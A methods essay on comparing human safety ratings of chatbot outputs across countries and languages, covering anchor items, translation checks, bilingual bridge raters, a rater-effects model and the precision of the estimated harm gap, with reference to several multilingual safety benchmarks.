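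Four recent benchmarks differ in what they share across languages. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 test items in 12 languages. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) uses 500 prompts about South Asian issues, written in English and translated by native speakers into 12 languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has separate prompts for each of ten countries. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions with images for Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

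| Benchmark | Who or what rates | Shared across languages or countries | Comparisons it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinguaSafe | Four LLMs, then human reviewers, rate the severity of prompts | The LLMs, and the English originals of some prompts | Models within a language |
| IndicSafe | GPT-4o rates every answer, and 18 bilingual people check 5% | The prompts and GPT-4o | Models within a language; languages only if GPT-4o is equally strict in all of them |
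| XL-SafetyBench | GPT-5.2 rates every answer, and one person per country checks a sample in seven countries | GPT-5.2 and 25 subcategories of harm | Models within a country |
| Pluralis | Three bilingual people rate each answer in a sample, and LLM judges produce the overall scores | The LLM judges, and under 1% of the text-image pairs between countries | Models within a country and language |

IndicSafe comes closest to a linked design, but its shared prompts aren't anchor items, because the chatbot writes a new answer in each language and the judge rates those answers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that the answers to a prompt got the same verdict in every language only 12.8% of the time. The answers may have differed that much, or GPT-4o, the judge, may have applied different standards in different languages. Its chance-corrected agreement with the human checkers ranged from 0.57 in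 Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi.

In XL-SafetyBench, attacks on ten leading models succeeded 57% of the time in the United Arab Emirates and 35% in the United States. But the attacks differed between the two countries, because Choi and colleagues adapted even the shared subcategories to local conditions. For example, "telecom phishing" became a scam involving a country's own banks or messaging apps. They also note that they can't separate the effect of a country from that of its language, because the benchmark uses only one language per country.

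Pluralis would be the easiest to link because its main annotation pools had to be fluent in both English and the language they were rating. If Parrish and colleagues had given every pool the same few dozen English answers to rate, they could have compared the pools' strictness without translating anything. They advise care in comparing countries, partly because the national teams combined their raters' scores in different ways.

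### Choosing the anchors

Suppose the developer from the opening example starts again and plans the links before collecting any ratings. Every rater now scores some anchor outputs as well as the chatbot's outputs in their own language.

The anchors should cover the whole scale. If they are all mild, they show where raters draw the line between 0 and 1 but not between 3 and 4, and the developer has to assume that strictness is the same at both ends. Four anchors near each of the five levels would make a set of 20. The anchors should also have a similar mix of harm types to the target outputs (the ones the developer wants to compare), because strictness can vary by type.

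The developer can use a pilot to spread the anchors over the scale, but should use evidence other than the scores to judge whether they are equivalent, such as what the outputs would lead to in each country. Keeping the outputs that both countries score alike would ruin the study, even though these look most equivalent. If country B's raters are generally 0.6 stricter, the outputs that get equal scores are the unusual ones that they happen to treat leniently. Anchors chosen this way would show no difference in strictness, and the whole 0.8 gap would look like a difference in harm.

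### Translating and checking them

Half of the anchors should come from the chatbot's outputs in country A and half from its outputs in country B. Suppose translation always makes a text seem 0.2 more harmful. If all the anchors came from country A, only country B's raters would read translations, and they would look 0.2 too strict. With half from each country, both groups read equal numbers of translations, so the errors cancel.

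Small mistakes matter because there are so few anchors. Reviewers checked 720 of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's translated prompts and replaced 28, about 4%. At that rate, a set of 20 anchors would contain about one bad translation. If that translation made the text two points more harmful in country B, the average gap over the 20 anchors would rise by 0.1, half of the harm gap the developer is trying to measure. Machine translation carries a much higher risk. Ning and colleagues found errors in 71% of an LLM's Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Further checking and rewriting cut these rates to 12% and 3%. A second bilingual person should therefore check every anchor, which takes little time for a set this small.

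The checker has to look for changes in harm as well as in meaning. Korean marks politeness in its grammar, and Parrish and colleagues note that the level of politeness affects how severe a cultural harm seems. Their Korean team wrote both honorific and casual versions of the prompts. A translator who uses the casual form for an English anchor may add an insult that wasn't in the original.

Ning and colleagues told their translators that a prompt's harm could increase but never decrease. This rule suits testing a chatbot's defences, because softened prompts would make the test too easy, but it would be a bad rule for anchors. If it made country B's versions 0.2 more harmful on average, the developer would mistake that 0.2 for rater strictness and underestimate the harm in country B by the same amount.

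Cultural adaptation raises a similar problem. Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, took harmful English prompts and made two versions of each in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. One was a direct translation, and the other replaced details with local people, laws and controversies. Four models gave unsafe responses 9.3 percentage points more often to the adapted versions. For prompts about false information, adaptation raised the rate by 20.3 points in Thai and lowered it by 15.5 in Korean. An LLM judged the responses, and the rates measure how models behave rather than how harmful a text is to its readers. Still, the two versions didn't test the same thing, and the difference varied by language.

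Anchors should therefore stay close to the original. But the direct translations averaged only 0.17 out of 3 for cultural depth, which suggests that local raters would find many of them foreign. A reasonable compromise is to change names, currencies and phone numbers but keep anything that affects the harm. An output that makes no sense without a local controversy belongs among the targets.

### Hiding the anchors among the targets

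Raters should see the anchors at random points in their normal work, in the same format as the other items. If all the anchors come first, raters may score them more carefully than the rest, or before they have settled on a standard.

After the study, the developer can ask the raters which outputs they thought were translations. If raters in country B noticed the translated anchors and scored them more leniently than the other outputs, the developer would underestimate how strictly they scored the targets.

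### Adding bilingual raters

Bilingual raters can score the targets from both countries in the original languages. These bridge raters provide a second link that doesn't depend on translation, though it does require each rater to keep the same standard in both languages. If they score country B's outputs 0.3 higher than country A's on average, they estimate a harm gap of 0.3, close to the 0.2 from the anchors. Agreement between the two links is reassuring because each is prone to different errors.

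Half of the bridge raters should come from each country, since V-Dem's experts judged their own countries more harshly than foreigners did. The developer should compare the bridge raters' scores with those of the other raters in their country, in case the bridge raters aren't typical.

Language may also influence the scores. Some psychological experiments have found that people judge moral wrongs less harshly when they read about them in a foreign language. Pluralis suggests that language could matter for safety ratings but doesn't test this. In South Korea, agreement between raters was above 0.9 for the English prompts and about 0.5 for the Korean ones. However, nine people from a commercial provider rated the English material, while nine of the paper's co-authors, most of them graduate students, rated the Korean. The Korean prompts also included versions in different styles. The drop in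 agreement could therefore come from the language, the raters or the prompts. If each group had rated half of the material in each language, Parrish and colleagues could have separated the effect of the raters from the effects of the language and prompts.

The developer can measure the effect by giving each bilingual rater half of the anchors in language A and half in language B, chosen at random. Suppose that reading in a foreign language lowers scores by *f*, and that the language B version of an anchor gets scores *t* higher than the language A version for any other reason, such as its translation. The average difference between the two versions (B minus A) is then

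t − f for raters whose first language is A

t + f for raters whose first language is B

If the differences are −0.1 and 0.3, *t* is their average, 0.1, and *f* is half the distance between them, 0.2. With equal numbers of bridge raters from each country, *f* cancels out of their estimate of the harm gap, but it would not cancel if they all came from country A.

A *t* of 0.1 is harder to interpret. The translations may be slightly harsher in language B, or reading in language B may lead people to think of readers in country B and apply that country's standards. The developer would have to go back to the texts to find out which.

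This matters for the shortcut of using English answers to link every Pluralis pool. Raters who are more lenient in English than in their own language would look too lenient on the anchors, and the size of the error could vary between countries.

### Fitting the model

The model for this study adds terms for individual raters and noise to the earlier one for crossed ratings. The score that rater *r* in group *g* gives to output *i* is

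x(r, i) = h(i) + s(g) + u(r) + d(i, g) + e(r, i)

As before, h(i) is the output's harm level, s(g) is the group's strictness, and d(i, g) is the group's particular reaction to that output. The new terms are u(r), which is how much stricter the rater is than the rest of the group, and e(r, i), which is noise.

The developer sets country A's strictness to zero and assumes that country B's particular reactions average zero over the anchors. This assumption is a weaker form of anchor equivalence, because individual anchors can be more harmful in one country as long as the differences average zero. The strictness gap is then 0.6 and the harm gap is 0.2, as in the opening example.

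Before using a single number for strictness, the developer should plot country B's average score for each anchor against country A's. If the points run parallel to the diagonal, a simple shift describes the difference well. If country B's scores are lower for mild anchors and higher for severe ones, its raters spread their scores more widely, and the analysis needs a model with separate thresholds.

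### Anchors that behave differently

Test designers usually look for items that work differently between groups and drop them. Suppose 16 of the 20 anchors score 0.35 higher in country B, while the other four, all insults to religion, score 1.6 higher. The strictness gap averaged over all 20 is 0.6. Dropping the four insults lowers it to 0.35 and raises the harm gap from 0.2 to 0.45.

The scores can't show why the four items stand out. A translator may have made them harsher, in which case the developer should fix or remove them. But if the translations are good, people in country B probably consider religious insults much more harmful, or such insults do more damage there. It may then be right to leave the four items out of the strictness estimate, because their scores reflect something besides strictness. But deleting them from the study would hide what may be its most important result,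 that people in country B need more protection from this kind of output.

Screening also treats whatever most anchors have in common as normal. If 16 of the anchors had been religious insults and four had been about medicines, the same procedure would have removed the medical ones. As with the vignettes, screening wouldn't detect a difference that affected every anchor equally. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will also flag about one of 20 anchors by chance, even if they all behave alike.

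A better procedure is to keep every anchor in the data and give the flagged ones a separate harm level for each country. The model no longer uses them to estimate strictness, but their scores remain in the results. The developer should set the flagging rule before seeing the scores. Bilingual reviewers who don't know which anchors were flagged should recheck all the translations, and the developer should report the harm gap with and without the flagged anchors.

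### How many anchors, and how many raters

In the example with the religious insults, the gap between the two countries varies from anchor to anchor with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A different set of anchors would therefore give a different strictness gap, much as VESCA's adjustments depended on which films the examiners marked. If the anchors are a random sample of possible anchors, the standard error from choosing 20 of them is

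0.5 / √20 = 0.11

The 95% confidence interval for the harm gap is 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.11, or about −0.02 to 0.42, so the developer can't rule out that the chatbot is equally harmful in both countries. With 80 anchors, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.31.

More raters do little to help. If *K* is the number of anchors, *n* is the number of ratings each anchor gets in each country, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1, then

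(standard error)² = 0.5² / K + 2 / (K × n)

Raters affect only the second part. (Differences in individual strictness largely cancel, because the same people score the anchors and the targets.)

| Ratings per anchor in each country | Standard error with 20 anchors | Standard error with 80 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.11 | 0.06 |

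The developer can get most of the benefit of 80 anchors without extra rating work. If 20 raters in each country all score the same 20 anchors, the standard error is 0.13. If each rater instead scores a different set of 20 from a pool of 80, with the same split in both countries, every anchor gets five ratings per country and the standard error is 0.09. The developer does have to translate and check 60 more texts.

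An analyst who leaves d(i, g) out of the model will miss this limit, because the software will treat the 20 anchors as the only possible ones and report an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows.

The anchors also need to be varied. If they fall into four types of harm and the gap differs only between types, 20 anchors give no more information than four, and the standard error is 0.5 / √4 = 0.25. Adding near-copies of the same insult wouldn't reduce it.

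These intervals leave out other errors, including the sampling error in the 0.8 gap between the targets. With 500 outputs per country and a standard deviation of 1 in their scores, the gap has a standard error of 0.06. Including this error widens the interval to between −0.05 and 0.45 for 20 anchors, and to between 0.03 and 0.37 for 80.

### If the anchors are not equally harmful

A larger uncertainty is whether the anchors are equally harmful on average. Suppose they are truly more harmful in country B by *h*. Of the 0.6 gap in their scores, only 0.6 − h then comes from strictness, so the harm gap is

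0.8 − (0.6 − h) = 0.2 + h

| Extra harm of the anchors in B (h) | Strictness gap | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

If *h* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, the harm gap could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If the gap is 0.8, the two groups of raters are equally strict and the raw comparison is correct. With 80 anchors, sampling error widens the range to 0.09–0.91. Thousands of anchors would narrow it only to 0.2–0.8.

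Evidence from outside the ratings can narrow the range of possible harm gaps. Suppose half of the anchors describe physical dangers, such as an overdose, that a pharmacologist confirms are equally serious in both countries. If the other half are between 0 and 0.6 more harmful in country B, the full set is on average between 0 and 0.3 more harmful there, and the harm gap is between 0.2 and 0.5. The developer could also estimate strictness from the physical dangers alone, but would then have to assume that raters are as strict about insults as they are about physical dangers.

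The right value of *h* also depends on whether the developer measures harm by a common standard or by each public's own standard, so two developers who agree on every score could still choose different rows of the table.

### What to publish

Other researchers can check these choices only if they have the individual ratings. The developer should publish each raw score with codes for the rater and the item. It should give each anchor the same item code in every language and include the text of each version. Majority votes and averages aren't enough, because they remove the differences between raters that a linking model uses. In Pluralis, reviewers reconciled the severity ratings, and the procedures for combining ratings varied between countries. Parrish and colleagues kept the individual annotators' labels, so an analyst could combine them consistently.

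A random code for each rater is enough to estimate that person's strictness, so the codes needn't reveal much about the raters. The three volunteers who annotated the Bangladeshi material gave no demographic information, partly because such a small group would have been easy to identify.

The developer should also describe the links between each pair of rater groups: how many anchors both groups scored, how many bridge raters connected them, and which country those raters came from. Readers also need to know which anchors the analysis flagged and what happened to them. The developer should not publish a comparison of harm levels for any pair with no direct or indirect links.

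Finally, the developer should report the uncorrected result next to the corrected one. For the study with 80 anchors, that would mean reporting a raw gap of 0.8, a corrected gap of 0.2 with an interval of 0.09 to 0.31 before accounting for other errors, and a range of 0.2 to 0.8 if the anchors are up to 0.6 more harmful in country B. A reader with better evidence about the anchors, or a different view of what counts as harm, could then recalculate the gap with another value of *h*.
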